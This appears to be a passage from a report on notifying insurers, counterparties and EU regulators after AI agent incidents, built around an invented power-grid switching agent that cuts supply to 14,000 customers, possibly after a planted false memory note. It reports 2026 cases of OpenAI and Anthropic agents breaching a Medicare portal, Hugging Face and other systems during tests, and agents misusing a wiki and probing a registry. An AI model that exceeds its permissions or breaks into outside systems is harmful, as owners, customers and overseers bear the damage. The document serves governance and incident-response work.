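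It also recommends that the message state what is at stake, ask a question the owner can answer in one line, list the options, recommend one and explain why the software can't decide. The alert on the Monday night could read:

> 14,000 customers lost power seconds after the agent opened switch 27. The software can't tell whether the command or a fault cut the power. The agent's switching permission is suspended. You can keep it suspended, allow one command, or restore it. The recommended option is to keep it suspended.

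Suspending the permission before anyone answers matters because the agent could otherwise take the disputed step while a person is still deciding. But pausing the agent for every doubtful case holds up harmless work. If each of the roughly 200 daily alerts from the weak detector paused the agent for ten minutes, the pauses would total more than 33 hours a day. Automatic suspension therefore suits only level 1, and it should cover only switching commands, so the agent can keep reading load figures and updating records.

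Pausing the agent can also be risky on a power network. If the agent has opened one switch and was about to close another, stopping it then could leave a hospital with a single supply line. The alert should list the unfinished steps, and the engineer should take over the switching plan as well as decide what to do about the agent.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) suggests measuring such a system by the serious actions it misses, the burden of false alarms, the time it takes to detect and contain a problem, and the share of unsafe actions it stops before they have an outside effect. An alert at 02:11 would have given the company a good detection time that Monday night, but the share of unsafe actions stopped would still have been zero, because no program was checking commands against Rule 2 before they were sent.

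## Giving notice to insurers, customers and owners of affected systems

The alert at 02:11 and the engineer's finding at 02:45 reach only the electricity company's staff. Its insurer, the software company and the water company whose pumps have stopped do not yet know about the agent. The insurance contract makes prompt notice a condition of payment, and contracts with the software company and large customers may also set deadlines. The water company may have no contract with the electricity company that covers notice.

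### Whether cover depends on the event or the claim

Liability insurance, which covers claims by other people, usually takes one of two forms. Occurrence cover pays if the injury or damage happened during the contract period, even if the injured person claims years later. Claims-made cover pays if the injured person claims during the contract period, even if the mistake happened earlier, though many such contracts exclude mistakes made before a set date. General liability insurance is usually occurrence cover, while professional liability insurance, which a software company would buy, is usually claims-made.

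Suppose the Monday was in mid-December and the electricity company's contracts run by calendar year. In March, a customer who fell on a dark staircase during the outage demands compensation.

| Cover | Did the company tell its insurer about the outage in December? | Contract that responds to the March demand |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | Either way | The old one, because the fall happened in December |
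| Claims-made | Yes | The old one, if it accepts notice of circumstances |
| Claims-made | No | The new one, unless it excludes events the company already knew about, as many do |

A company with claims-made cover can therefore end up without cover under either contract if it does not notify its insurer in December. A notice of circumstances, which describes an event that may lead to a claim, prevents this. The insurer then treats a later claim from that event as if it had arrived during the old contract.

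Contracts differ on how probable a claim has to be. English courts have read "may give rise to a claim" as a real possibility, and "likely" as a chance of at least 50 percent. The outage could meet even the stricter test. If each of the 14,000 customers has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making an injury claim, the chance of at least one claim is about 75 percent:

```
1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^14,000 ≈ 0.75
```

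No particular customer is likely to claim, so the notice should describe the outage and the kinds of claim it could cause. It should give the time, the lines and number of customers affected, and the provisional cause. A sentence such as "our agent may have caused problems this year" would probably be too vague to count as notice.

Some claims-made contracts also require the company to report the claim to the insurer before the contract ends. If the contract ends on 31 December, and a customer's demand arrives on 30 December but a clerk forwards it on 6 January, the company can lose cover for a claim that arrived in time. Many of these contracts allow an extra month or two for reporting, and a buyer should check for this. A demand from the electricity company to the software company is itself a claim, so it can start the software company's own time limit for giving notice.

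### What late notice costs

The company's claim for its own 1.9 million euros depends on when the outage began, so the contract year isn't in doubt. Late notice is still a risk. Suppose the company waits two months before giving notice, a crew replaces the switch during that time, and the insurer has to spend 100,000 euros on tests that an early inspection would have avoided. With timely notice, the insurer would have owed 1,485,000 euros.

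| Law that governs the contract | General rule on late notice | Likely result here, in euros |
|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | If the contract makes timely notice a "condition precedent" to payment, the insurer can refuse. Otherwise it pays, and can claim damages for what the delay cost it | 0 or 1,385,000 |
| Most US states | For cover that depends on the event, the insurer must show that the delay harmed its position. Courts usually enforce claims-made reporting deadlines strictly | 1,485,000, or 0 if a court finds the harm serious enough |
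| Australia | Under section 54 of the Insurance Contracts Act 1984, the insurer generally can't refuse, but can subtract what the delay cost it | 1,385,000 |
| Germany | Under the Insurance Contract Act, the result depends on how far the company was at fault and whether the delay made a difference | 1,385,000 to 1,485,000, unless the company acted fraudulently |
| France | The insurer can rely on a clause that cancels cover for late notice only if it proves that the delay harmed it | 0 under such a clause |

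These are general rules with exceptions, and courts could apply them differently to the same facts. But because the rules differ, the company should find out which law governs its contract before an incident. New York adds a time limit to the American rule for liability insurance. If notice comes within two years of when it was due, the insurer has to prove that the delay caused harm. If it comes later, the policyholder has to prove that there was no harm.

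Good records help a company that gives notice late, because an insurer that has the complete trace, the sensor readings and the old switch will struggle to show that the delay harmed it. Crews should therefore keep the parts they replace.

A French rule could also apply if an intruder planted the false maintenance note. Since 2023, a business can collect insurance for losses from a computer attack only if it files a criminal complaint within 72 hours of learning of the attack. A company that spends a week deciding whether the note was an attack or a typing mistake could lose its cover.

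### Awareness when nobody has read the log

Suppose the electricity company's insurance contract requires notice within 72 hours after the company "becomes aware" of an event that may lead to a claim. The 72 hours could start at several points during the Monday night.

| Possible starting point | Notice due |
|---|---|
| Monday 02:10: logs record the fourth command and the dead lines | Thursday 02:10 |
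| Monday 02:11: control-room staff see the outage | Thursday 02:11 |
| Monday 02:45: the engineer records that the command probably caused it | Thursday 02:45 |
| Monday 09:00: the insurance manager reads the alert | Thursday 09:00 |
| Thursday 16:00: the investigation reports a probable cause | Sunday 16:00 |

Which of the Monday times applies makes little difference. But a company that waits for Thursday's report before contacting its insurer will have missed the deadline on every reading except the one that counts from that report. The insurer also has a good argument that anyone who sees 14,000 customers lose power knows of an event that may lead to a claim.

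It is harder to date the company's awareness of an event that triggers no alert. Suppose the agent cuts power to a single cold store on 1 September. Rule 3 doesn't alert anyone, because fewer than 100 customers are affected, and the violation goes onto a list that nobody opens until the owner complains about spoiled food on 20 September. Notice given on 21 September is on time if the company became aware on the 20th, but 17 days late if it became aware on the 1st.

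The company can argue that only people can have awareness. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a dispute over trades made by software, Singapore's Court of Appeal looked for the relevant knowledge in the minds of the programmers, not in the program. The case gives the company only limited support. It concerned mistakes in forming contracts, and the trading programs were deterministic (the same input always produced the same output), whereas nobody programmed the agent's decision about the cold store.

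The insurer can answer that the company had the information and chose not to look at it. Similarly, for disclosures a buyer must make before taking out business insurance, the UK's Insurance Act 2015 treats the buyer as knowing what a reasonable search of its information would have revealed. That rule doesn't govern notice of claims, but an insurer could argue for the same approach. The argument is stronger if the contract includes the words "or should reasonably have become aware", and strongest if the software phoned an engineer who ignored the call.

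A contract can settle when the notice period starts by naming the people whose knowledge counts, such as the insurance manager and the company's chief lawyer. This keeps the period from starting before anyone has read the log, but it also gives staff a reason to keep bad news from those people. A better clause might start the period when a named person learns of the event or, at the latest, seven days after the software records a serious violation. If a contract has no such clause, the company should count from when the software recorded the event.

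### Notice clauses between companies

The electricity company and the software company each have information that the other lacks. The distributor can see which lines went dead, and the software company may know that the same version of the agent miscounted commands for another customer last week. A notice clause in their contract should therefore bind both. An invented example:

> Each party will tell the other within 12 hours of having reason to suspect that the agent contributed to harm or exceeded its permissions, including in work for another customer. The notifying party will phone the other's duty contact and confirm by email. Both parties will then suspend deletion of relevant records. Notice is not an admission of fault.

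"Reason to suspect" triggers notice earlier than "confirms" or "determines". Either of those words would let a party investigate for months before it had to give notice. The other customer's name can stay confidential. Deletion needs to be suspended because the software company may hold prompts and scaffolding logs that its normal settings would erase before investigators ask for them.

Deadlines also add up along a chain of contracts. If the software company has 72 hours to report a defect to the electricity company, and the electricity company then has 24 hours to tell a hospital, the hospital could wait four days without either company breaking its contract. The companies should set their deadlines by working backwards from how soon the hospital needs to know. If it needs a warning within 24 hours, each company could have 12 hours.

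How notice is delivered can matter as much as when. Many commercial contracts require formal notice to go to a stated address or mailbox, so a message in the software company's support chat may not count. Telling an insurance broker may not count as telling the insurer, because a broker usually acts for the buyer.

The insurer also has an interest in these notices because, after paying a claim, it can usually take over the electricity company's right to recover the money from the software company (subrogation). If the electricity company has already missed a deadline for claiming under its contract with the software company, the insurer may recover nothing and seek the money from its own customer instead.

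Customers need a different message. At 02:20 a household wants to know how long the power will be off, and a hospital running on its generator needs an estimate it can plan around. The company should avoid guessing at the cause, because if it blames "a technical fault", it will seem to have hidden the agent's role when that comes out. Liability insurance contracts often forbid the insured to admit liability without the insurer's consent, although German law makes such clauses ineffective. The company can say that a switching command preceded the outage and that it is investigating, without admitting legal fault.

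Some large customers will have supply contracts with a force majeure clause, which excuses a failure caused by events beyond the supplier's control and often requires prompt notice. A storm might qualify, but a command from the company's own agent almost certainly would not. If the company sends a force majeure notice before checking the agent's log, it could end up defending a false statement.

### The Medicare portal, June to September 2026

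Contract clauses don't help an organisation when the agent that enters its system belongs to someone it has no contract with. When an OpenAI agent got into the Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, OpenAI decided when to give notice and whom to notify. This timeline follows the official emails reported by Information Age and uses Australian Eastern Standard Time. The announcement date comes from Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

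| Date | What happened | Days since entry |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5am | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42am | OpenAI emails Services Australia's public inbox for security tips | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12pm | Staff start work on the email | 84 |
| 15 September, 5.26pm | Services Australia tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the digital intelligence agency | 88 |
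| 15 September, 6pm | Services Australia takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the AI Safety Institute hear of it | 92 |
| 24 September | The government announces the breach | 97 |

The usual count of 84 days from entry to email dates the entry in a time zone where it was still 18 June and the email in Australian time. In a single time zone, the gap is just under 83 days. A report with a legal deadline should state its time zone to avoid this kind of discrepancy.

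Detection took up the longest part of the delay. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), which reproduces much of OpenAI's public statement, OpenAI found the activity in mid-August, when it reviewed earlier training and evaluation after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have caught the activity and paged staff. Services Australia's systems also failed to detect it, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the government would investigate why. OpenAI had no difficulty attributing the breach because it found it in records of its own agent's work.

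OpenAI then waited at least 29 days before telling anyone at Services Australia. Kwon told the inquiry that the company had wanted more of the facts first. OpenAI apologised for both the breach and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

The choice of recipient caused less delay but made the message easier to misjudge. Kwon said staff had seen a technical situation and looked for "technical counterparties", according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. The email described a "security vulnerability", and Services Australia treated it as one, spending its first working days confirming that the weakness existed. A message with the subject "our agent entered your system on 19 June" might have reached the agency's leadership sooner.

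The email also seems to have been wrong about credentials. It told Services Australia that OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had accessed any, and a briefing to the responsible minister on 18 September repeated this. OpenAI's statement of 28 September, as IT-Online reproduces it, lists credentials among what the model retrieved. An agency that believes its credentials are safe has less reason to change them. Early notice has this weakness, and the remedy is to label such findings as provisional and phone the recipient as soon as they change.

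The sender of a first notice should also say whether and when it intends to publish the incident. On 18 September, a member of the minister's staff saw news reports that OpenAI planned to publish some incidents within six business days and others within twelve, and asked whether the Medicare breach would be among them. Services Australia's head of cybersecurity decided to ask OpenAI to publish nothing about the breach unless both sides agreed.

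### Hugging Face, July 2026

In the Hugging Face case, by contrast, the victim noticed first. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported an intrusion by an autonomous agent system and said the company did not know which model was behind it. Hugging Face had told law enforcement, promised to contact affected parties directly, and advised all users to replace their access tokens as a precaution. A general warning makes sense when a company can't yet list who has been harmed.

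OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives the company's side of the timeline. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. On 19 July a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems, but nobody connected it with Hugging Face. On 20 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again, this time about the stolen credentials, and Hugging Face reported that its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server and an outside account the agents had used.

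OpenAI published its first account the next day, calling the matter a security incident during model evaluation (OpenAI, 2026). The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement, although its chief executive said he strongly believed there had been no malicious intent.

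OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the same day it had evidence that its agents were involved, so the delay came from detection and attribution. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that an internal team saw in late May that models under test were reaching the open internet, and that the models began finding Hugging Face credentials around the same time. OpenAI believes those early finds were unrelated to the July breach, so a warning in May might not have prevented it. Hugging Face would still have wanted to know that an outside company's agents held its credentials.

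By the call on 17 July, Hugging Face had publicly described an attack by autonomous agents, and OpenAI was testing agents on cyberattacks. If OpenAI had asked on the call whether its own systems appeared in Hugging Face's logs, as well as whether its data was safe, the companies might have made the connection three days earlier. This is easier to see in hindsight, but the question takes little effort to ask. An organisation whose agents can reach outside systems should search its traces for the victim's name whenever it reads about an unexplained attack by an AI agent.

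### Anthropic's disclosure and what each company changed

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The public disclosure therefore came at least three months after the earliest evaluation, a gap similar to the 97 days in the Medicare case. However, the date of public disclosure is a poor measure of when victims were notified, because a company can inform them privately long before.

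At the Australian inquiry in October, Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said the company would tell Australian authorities about any misaligned activity "within a matter of days, or sooner", according to Information Age. He also said that Anthropic had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no breach of Australian government sites. Outsiders did not directly observe either company's search of its own records, so they have to take such results largely on trust.

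The Medicare and Hugging Face cases went wrong at different stages.

| Stage | Medicare portal | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Owner detects the intrusion | Not before the email | Within days |
| OpenAI detects its agents' activity | Up to 54 days later | Early signs in late May; the alert that started the response on 19 July |
| OpenAI attributes it to its agents | Immediate, from its own records | 20 July, after comparing evidence |
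| OpenAI decides to tell the owner | At least 29 days | Same day |
| Recipient | A public inbox | A company already investigating |

More monitoring would have helped in both cases, but it wouldn't have shortened the 29 days. To notify people sooner, someone needs the authority to send a notice and a deadline for doing so. OpenAI's technical report says the company will define who decides on pausing activity, isolating systems and "coordinating affected-party notifications where appropriate". "Where appropriate" allows the same delay unless the company also defines when notice is appropriate. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI would now notify affected parties before it fully understood an incident. KBC reports that OpenAI told the New South Wales government about another breach within 48 hours, but that is one case, from the weeks when OpenAI faced the most scrutiny.

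Notifying affected organisations is difficult partly because there are so many records to search. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents and is spending over $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of records, according to Information Age. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that the review goes back to November 2025. A company with a backlog like that should rank its notices by what the recipient can still do to limit the harm. An organisation whose stolen credentials still work needs a call that day, while one whose public statistics an agent downloaded can be emailed later.

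Nobody will read a message sent to the water company's customer service address at 02:20 on a Monday. The electricity distributor should have the number of the water company's control room and a named person responsible for calling it, who should keep calling until somebody confirms that they understand the message. The caller needs to give only four facts: the power failed at 02:10, a command from the distributor's AI agent may have caused the failure, the distributor has suspended the agent's switching permission, and the next update will come at 03:00.

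## Incident reporting duties in the European Union

The electricity company also has to report the outage to public authorities. In the EU, its first report is probably due within 24 hours under cybersecurity and critical infrastructure laws, which apply whether or not an AI agent is involved. Article 73 of the AI Act separately covers serious incidents involving AI systems, but the Monday outage probably doesn't meet the definition of a serious incident, and the article may not bind anyone yet.

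### Who reports under Article 73

The provider of a high-risk AI system, the software company in the invented example, must report the incident. It reports to the market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products on sale, in the member state where the incident happened. Article 73 sets a maximum reporting time for each kind of harm. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* suggests how to judge whether a harm is serious enough to report.

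| Harm listed in the Act | Outer limit | Interpretation in the draft guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Death of a person | 10 days | Includes deaths the system caused indirectly |
| Serious harm to a person's health | 15 days | Includes any condition that needs a hospital stay |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | The disruption must be both serious and irreversible |
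| Breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights | 15 days | Only significant interference on a large scale |
| Serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days | For property, damage that leaves it unfit for its purpose |

The two-day limit also applies to a serious incident that is a "widespread infringement", which roughly means a breach of EU law that harms the shared interests of people in several member states.

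The electricity company, as the deployer, also has duties. If it identifies a serious incident, it must immediately tell the software company, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The draft guidance takes "immediately" to mean within 24 hours. If the software company doesn't answer within 24 hours, its reporting duties pass to the electricity company, which should therefore know in advance how to file a report.

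After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and correct the fault. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures. National authorities report every serious incident to the Commission.

### What starts the time limits

The final reporting deadlines are counted from when the provider becomes aware of the incident, but the provider must report sooner if it establishes a causal link or the reasonable likelihood of one.

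For a death, the provider must report as soon as it suspects a causal relationship, which takes less evidence than a reasonable likelihood. On the scale suggested for attribution events, "probable" should count as a reasonable likelihood, and "possible" may be enough for a suspicion.

Suppose a customer's home ventilator stops during the outage and the customer dies. The electricity company hears of the death at 10:00 on Wednesday and tells the software company at 15:00. The engineer recorded on Monday night that the agent probably caused the outage, so the software company has reason to suspect a link as soon as it reads the message and should report that afternoon. The ten-day limit, which ends on the Saturday of the following week, would matter only if nobody had yet connected the agent with the outage.

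Under the article, the days run from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware, but the article doesn't specify when the deployer's awareness applies. In the ventilator case, the two possible starting points are five hours apart. Under the two-day limit, a deployer that took the full 24 hours to inform the provider could use up half the time. This is another reason for the two companies to agree on a 12-hour notice clause.

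Article 73 also requires the provider to inform the authorities before it investigates in a way that alters the system and could affect later findings about the cause. The draft guidance counts software updates, configuration changes and edits to log files as possible alterations. If the software company wants to install a corrected version on Tuesday, it should tell the authority first and keep the old version. It can replay the 02:10 decision on a copy without altering the system.

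### Testing the Monday outage

Article 73 covers only high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act lists the uses that make a system high-risk, and point 2 of that list covers safety components in the running of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed the definition of "safety component". It now excludes systems that companies use solely for non-safety aspects of activities such as automation or service efficiency, unless a failure would endanger health and safety.

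A tool that only schedules repair crews would probably fall outside this definition. The hypothetical agent also opens switches on lines that may serve hospitals, so it is probably high-risk.

The outage then has to be a "serious and irreversible disruption". An electricity network is critical infrastructure, and the draft guidance gives disruption of social and economic activities as an example of a serious disruption. A three-hour power cut to 14,000 customers probably qualifies. The draft's examples of irreversible disruption are much more severe:

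- somebody has to rebuild physical infrastructure, or the event has destroyed specialised equipment that isn't readily available
- water, soil or air is contaminated
- essential records are lost and nobody can reliably reconstruct them
- a critical point such as a power substation is out of action for years

None of these happened on Monday. Power came back after three hours and crews found no failed component, so the outage was reversible. If the fourth command had overloaded and destroyed a transformer that took two years to replace, the outage would have met both tests.

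The word "irreversible" excludes many disruptions. A blackout could cover a whole country for a day and still be reversible if the equipment survived, although any resulting deaths or serious injuries would count separately. If a company can't tell within two days whether the damage is permanent, the draft advises it to send an initial report.

The other listed harms don't clearly apply either. The company lost 1.9 million euros, which the OECD's definition of an AI incident would treat as harm to property. But the draft guidance measures harm to property by repair costs and whether the property still works, so overtime and lost revenue probably don't count, though spoiled food in a customer's cold store might.

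A fall on a dark staircase would count as serious harm to health if it put the customer in hospital, because the draft includes indirect effects. If the companies first heard of the fall from a letter in March, the 15-day period would start then.

The software company could still object that the electricity company's false maintenance note caused the outage, since the draft excludes incidents that result from unexpected errors by users. That objection seems weak for a mistyped line number, because providers should expect typos. But many agent incidents start with bad information from the deployer, so a broad reading of the exclusion would leave many of them unreported.

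### Sectors that already have reporting rules

Paragraph 9 may also exempt electricity systems from most of Article 73. It lets some providers of Annex III systems report only breaches of fundamental rights, because other EU laws already impose equivalent reporting duties on them. The draft guidance extends this to all AI systems covered by point 2 of Annex III. In its example, a provider would still have to report a system that decides which areas lose power in a shortage and systematically cuts off poorer areas because it relies on a proxy for household income.

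This interpretation goes further than the article, which makes the exemption depend on the provider's other duties. The other laws apply to the electricity company, but it is the deployer. If they don't apply to the software company, paragraph 9 doesn't exempt it. The draft also contradicts itself, because an earlier passage says that an irreversible disruption reported under EU network security law should also count as a serious incident under the AI Act.

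The difference matters if, for example, the agent closes a switch on a line where a crew is working and the current kills a worker, but no customer loses power. Under the text of Article 73, the software company has to report the death within ten days. Under the draft's interpretation, it doesn't, and the infrastructure rules may not apply either because the supply continued. Workplace safety law would probably still require a report, but to an authority that isn't looking for faults in AI agents.

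Under the draft's interpretation, the two-day limit would also cover few incidents, because the AI Act takes its definition of critical infrastructure from one of the laws that trigger the exemption.

### The position in October 2026

The draft guidance on reporting serious incidents doesn't seem to have become final. Article 73 gave the Commission until 2 August 2025 to issue the guidance. The Commission published the draft on 26 September 2025 and invited comments until 7 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025). In *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* (2025), Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a summary from about that date, lists new guidance on risk classification, general-purpose AI and transparency, but none on serious incidents. Companies can use the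 draft to predict what the Commission will accept, but neither the draft nor a final version would bind the courts.

The effect of the Omnibus on Article 73 is harder to work out. It postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the high-risk rules. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, outside the postponed sections, and the Omnibus amends Articles 72 and 75 but none between them. Read literally, Article 73 has therefore applied since 2 August 2026.

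But Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is in Section 1 of Chapter III. Until that section applies, no system is legally high-risk, so no provider has anything to report under Article 73. This is an inference from reading the two laws together, and an authority might disagree. The deployer's duty to inform the provider is in Section 3, so the Omnibus postponed that too.

An Annex III system that a provider put on the market before 2 December 2027 is also exempt from the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly. This gives four possibilities for the invented agent.

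| When the outage happens | Does Article 73 bind the software company? |
|---|---|
| Before 2 August 2026 | No |
| From 2 August 2026 to 1 December 2027 | Probably not, because no rule in force classifies the agent as high-risk |
| From 2 December 2027, if the company first supplied this type of agent earlier | Only after a significant change to its design |
| From 2 December 2027, if the agent is new | Yes, if the harm is on the list and no exemption applies |

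The exemption may not last long for agents, because a software company may replace its agent's underlying model several times a year, whereas a lift can keep the same design for twenty years. Disputes over whether a new model is a "significant change" in design will probably become common.

The Omnibus also changed who receives some reports. If the same company, or companies in the same group, developed both a general-purpose model and the AI system built on it, the provider reports serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. This would apply to a developer that sells a recruitment agent built on its own model. Systems for critical infrastructure are an exception, so reports about a switching agent would still go to the national authority.

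### Deadlines that already apply

Several other EU laws can require a report after an agent incident, and they don't depend on the AI Act's definition of high-risk.

| Law | Who reports | What has to be reported | Time limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 directive on network security, Article 23 | Essential and important entities, including energy companies | A significant incident, such as one that causes or could cause severe disruption of services | Early warning within 24 hours of awareness; notification within 72 hours of awareness; final report within a month of the notification |
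| Critical Entities Resilience Directive (CER) | Organisations a member state has identified as critical | An incident that significantly disrupts an essential service or could do so | 24 hours |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 33 | The organisation that controls the personal data | A personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours after awareness, where feasible |
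| Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), Article 19 | Banks, insurers and other financial entities | A major incident affecting their information technology | First notice within 4 hours of classifying the incident as major and 24 hours of awareness; intermediate report 72 hours after the first notice; final report a month after that |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of connected devices and software | A vulnerability that attackers are exploiting, or a severe incident affecting the product's security | 24 hours; 72 hours; final report 14 days after a fix is available for a vulnerability, or a month after the 72-hour notification for an incident |

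NIS2 and the CER are directives, so each member state applies them through its own law, and details such as the receiving authority vary.

The control room saw the outage at 02:11 on Monday. If the outage is a significant incident under NIS2, the early warning is due by 02:11 on Tuesday and the notification by 02:11 on Thursday. Investigators don't report a probable cause until 16:00 on Thursday, so the company has to send the notification while its attribution record still lists the cause as unknown. The final report goes to a cybersecurity authority about a month later. It must include the likely root cause, so it should mention the agent.

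NIS2 defines an incident as an event that compromises data, or services that depend on network and information systems. The definition doesn't mention an attacker, so an event can qualify even if nobody attacked the company. It is debatable whether the definition covers the electricity supply itself or only the computers that control it. The Commission assumes in its draft guidance that an AI malfunction can lead to a NIS2 report, so it is safer to send the early warning.

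The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, although most of its other requirements start in December 2027, according to Mondaq's *Connected Devices And Software* (2026). In the invented case, the duty to report could depend on how the false maintenance note got into the agent's memory. If an intruder planted it by exploiting a weakness in the agent's software, the software company would have to send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the attack, but it would have nothing to report if a planner had mistyped a line number. The law may also not cover an agent that the software company runs entirely as an online service, because it applies to products and the remote processing they need.

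An agent can cause a personal data breach without an intruder. If an electricity distributor's agent emailed the wrong contractor a list of customers who depend on medical equipment at home, the distributor would normally have 72 hours to tell the data protection authority. DORA would apply if a claims-handling agent at the distributor's insurer failed badly, but it doesn't apply to the distributor itself.

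The same event could therefore require reports to three or four authorities under different definitions and deadlines. The Commission promises in its draft guidance to explain later how the AI Act's reporting duty fits with the others. Until it does, the company should record separately when it became aware of each relevant fact, such as the outage, the agent's role, a death or an intruder.

### Duties on the companies that make the models

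The AI Act also has a reporting duty for providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. These are the most capable models, which many other products build on. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Article 55 requires the provider to track and document serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office "without undue delay", but it sets no deadline in days.

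The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that companies can use to show compliance, adds specific deadlines, which are listed in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

| Serious incident | First report within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
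| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

After the first report, the provider sends an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. It may group similar incidents in one report if it meets the deadline for the earliest. Article 73 has no equivalent to the five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches, a category that fits the incidents of summer 2026 much better than the others do. On 20 July, OpenAI connected its agents with the Hugging Face attack. If that counts as the date of awareness, a company following the code would have had until 25 July to report.

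In the invented example, this duty would fall on the maker of the agent's underlying model, a firm that knows nothing about the control room. The electricity company has a contract with the software company, which has one with the model maker. A warning about the model therefore has to pass through two contracts, and both should contain a notice clause.

### What OpenAI reported to the Commission

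The Commission has been able to enforce the duties on model providers since 2 August 2026. Cases since then have tested what "serious" means.

Between 11 May and 2 July, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a German site for programmers, as a message board. Four researchers attributed 14,666 edits on 4,584 pages to 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). Some of the agents tried to exploit the site's security flaws. Asked about the case on 7 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had sent an incident report. He would not say when it had arrived, and stressed that such reports must describe the proposed measures accurately.

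News outlets disagree on what that report covered. Benin Web TV's *OpenAI : l'UE reçoit un rapport sur un site allemand détourné* (2026) says it concerned the wiki. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026), published 11 days after Regnier spoke, says OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face attack but not the wiki case. Regnier didn't name the reported incident in the remarks ABC Color quotes, so the outlets may have understood him differently.

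Euractiv's main story is about RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. Independent researchers said OpenAI agents targeted it in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it couldn't confirm the attempts. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be interpreting the reporting duty narrowly.

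The text partly supports that interpretation. A wiki's owners can usually restore earlier versions of its pages, so the edits may not be serious harm to property. Downloading public files harms nobody, and a failed attempt to exploit a flaw may not be a "breach". The Hugging Face attack, in which agents broke into another company's servers, was much more clearly reportable. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) reach the same conclusion in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, but warn that future incidents may not be reportable.

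The Commission has begun requesting information from AI providers without waiting for reports, and by 1 September it had sent formal requests to more than 30 of them. It later sent requests to OpenAI about Hugging Face and to Anthropic about the three organisations its models had breached. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, the AI Office found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient.

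Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen said the requests cover security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Legal experts dispute whether the Act applies to these incidents at all. One possible objection is that they happened during testing, whereas the Act's duties fall on providers that place models on the EU market. If that objection succeeded, an agent that escaped from a test could do damage that its developer had no duty to report.

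### Harm, compromise and shared causes

The cases show a limit in the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, which covers only incidents that have led to a listed harm. NIS2 and the CER also cover incidents that could have caused severe disruption. If a safety device had blocked the agent's fourth command, nobody would have had to report it to an AI authority. Nor would anyone have had to report an attacker who planted a false note in the agent's memory in January, until the agent acted on it and caused a listed harm. The code's five-day limit partly fills this gap for model makers, but Article 73 contains nothing similar for high-risk systems.

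The argument for requiring harm is that authorities can handle only so many reports. In its draft guidance, the Commission makes this point about fundamental rights, warning of reports that need no action. If the hypothetical agent breaks a rule twice a day, reporting every violation would send the authority about 730 reports a year from one company. But the draft also lists early warning as the first purpose of Article 73, and reports made only after irreversible damage provide little warning. A compromise would be to report blocked or failed actions that would probably have caused a listed harm. The electricity company would then report a command that would have cut off a hospital, but not a fourth command to a line that a crew had already disconnected.

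DLA Piper (2025) reports broad industry criticism that the definition's key terms are undefined or vague, which makes it difficult to build a compliance process around them.

Fernández Ashman and colleagues object that the draft assumes one system and one event, and this objection applies to its test of causation. The draft treats an incident as a cause of harm only if the harm would not, or would probably not, have occurred without it. If three agents overload a power line and any two would have been enough, none of them meets that test, and no provider has to report the outage.

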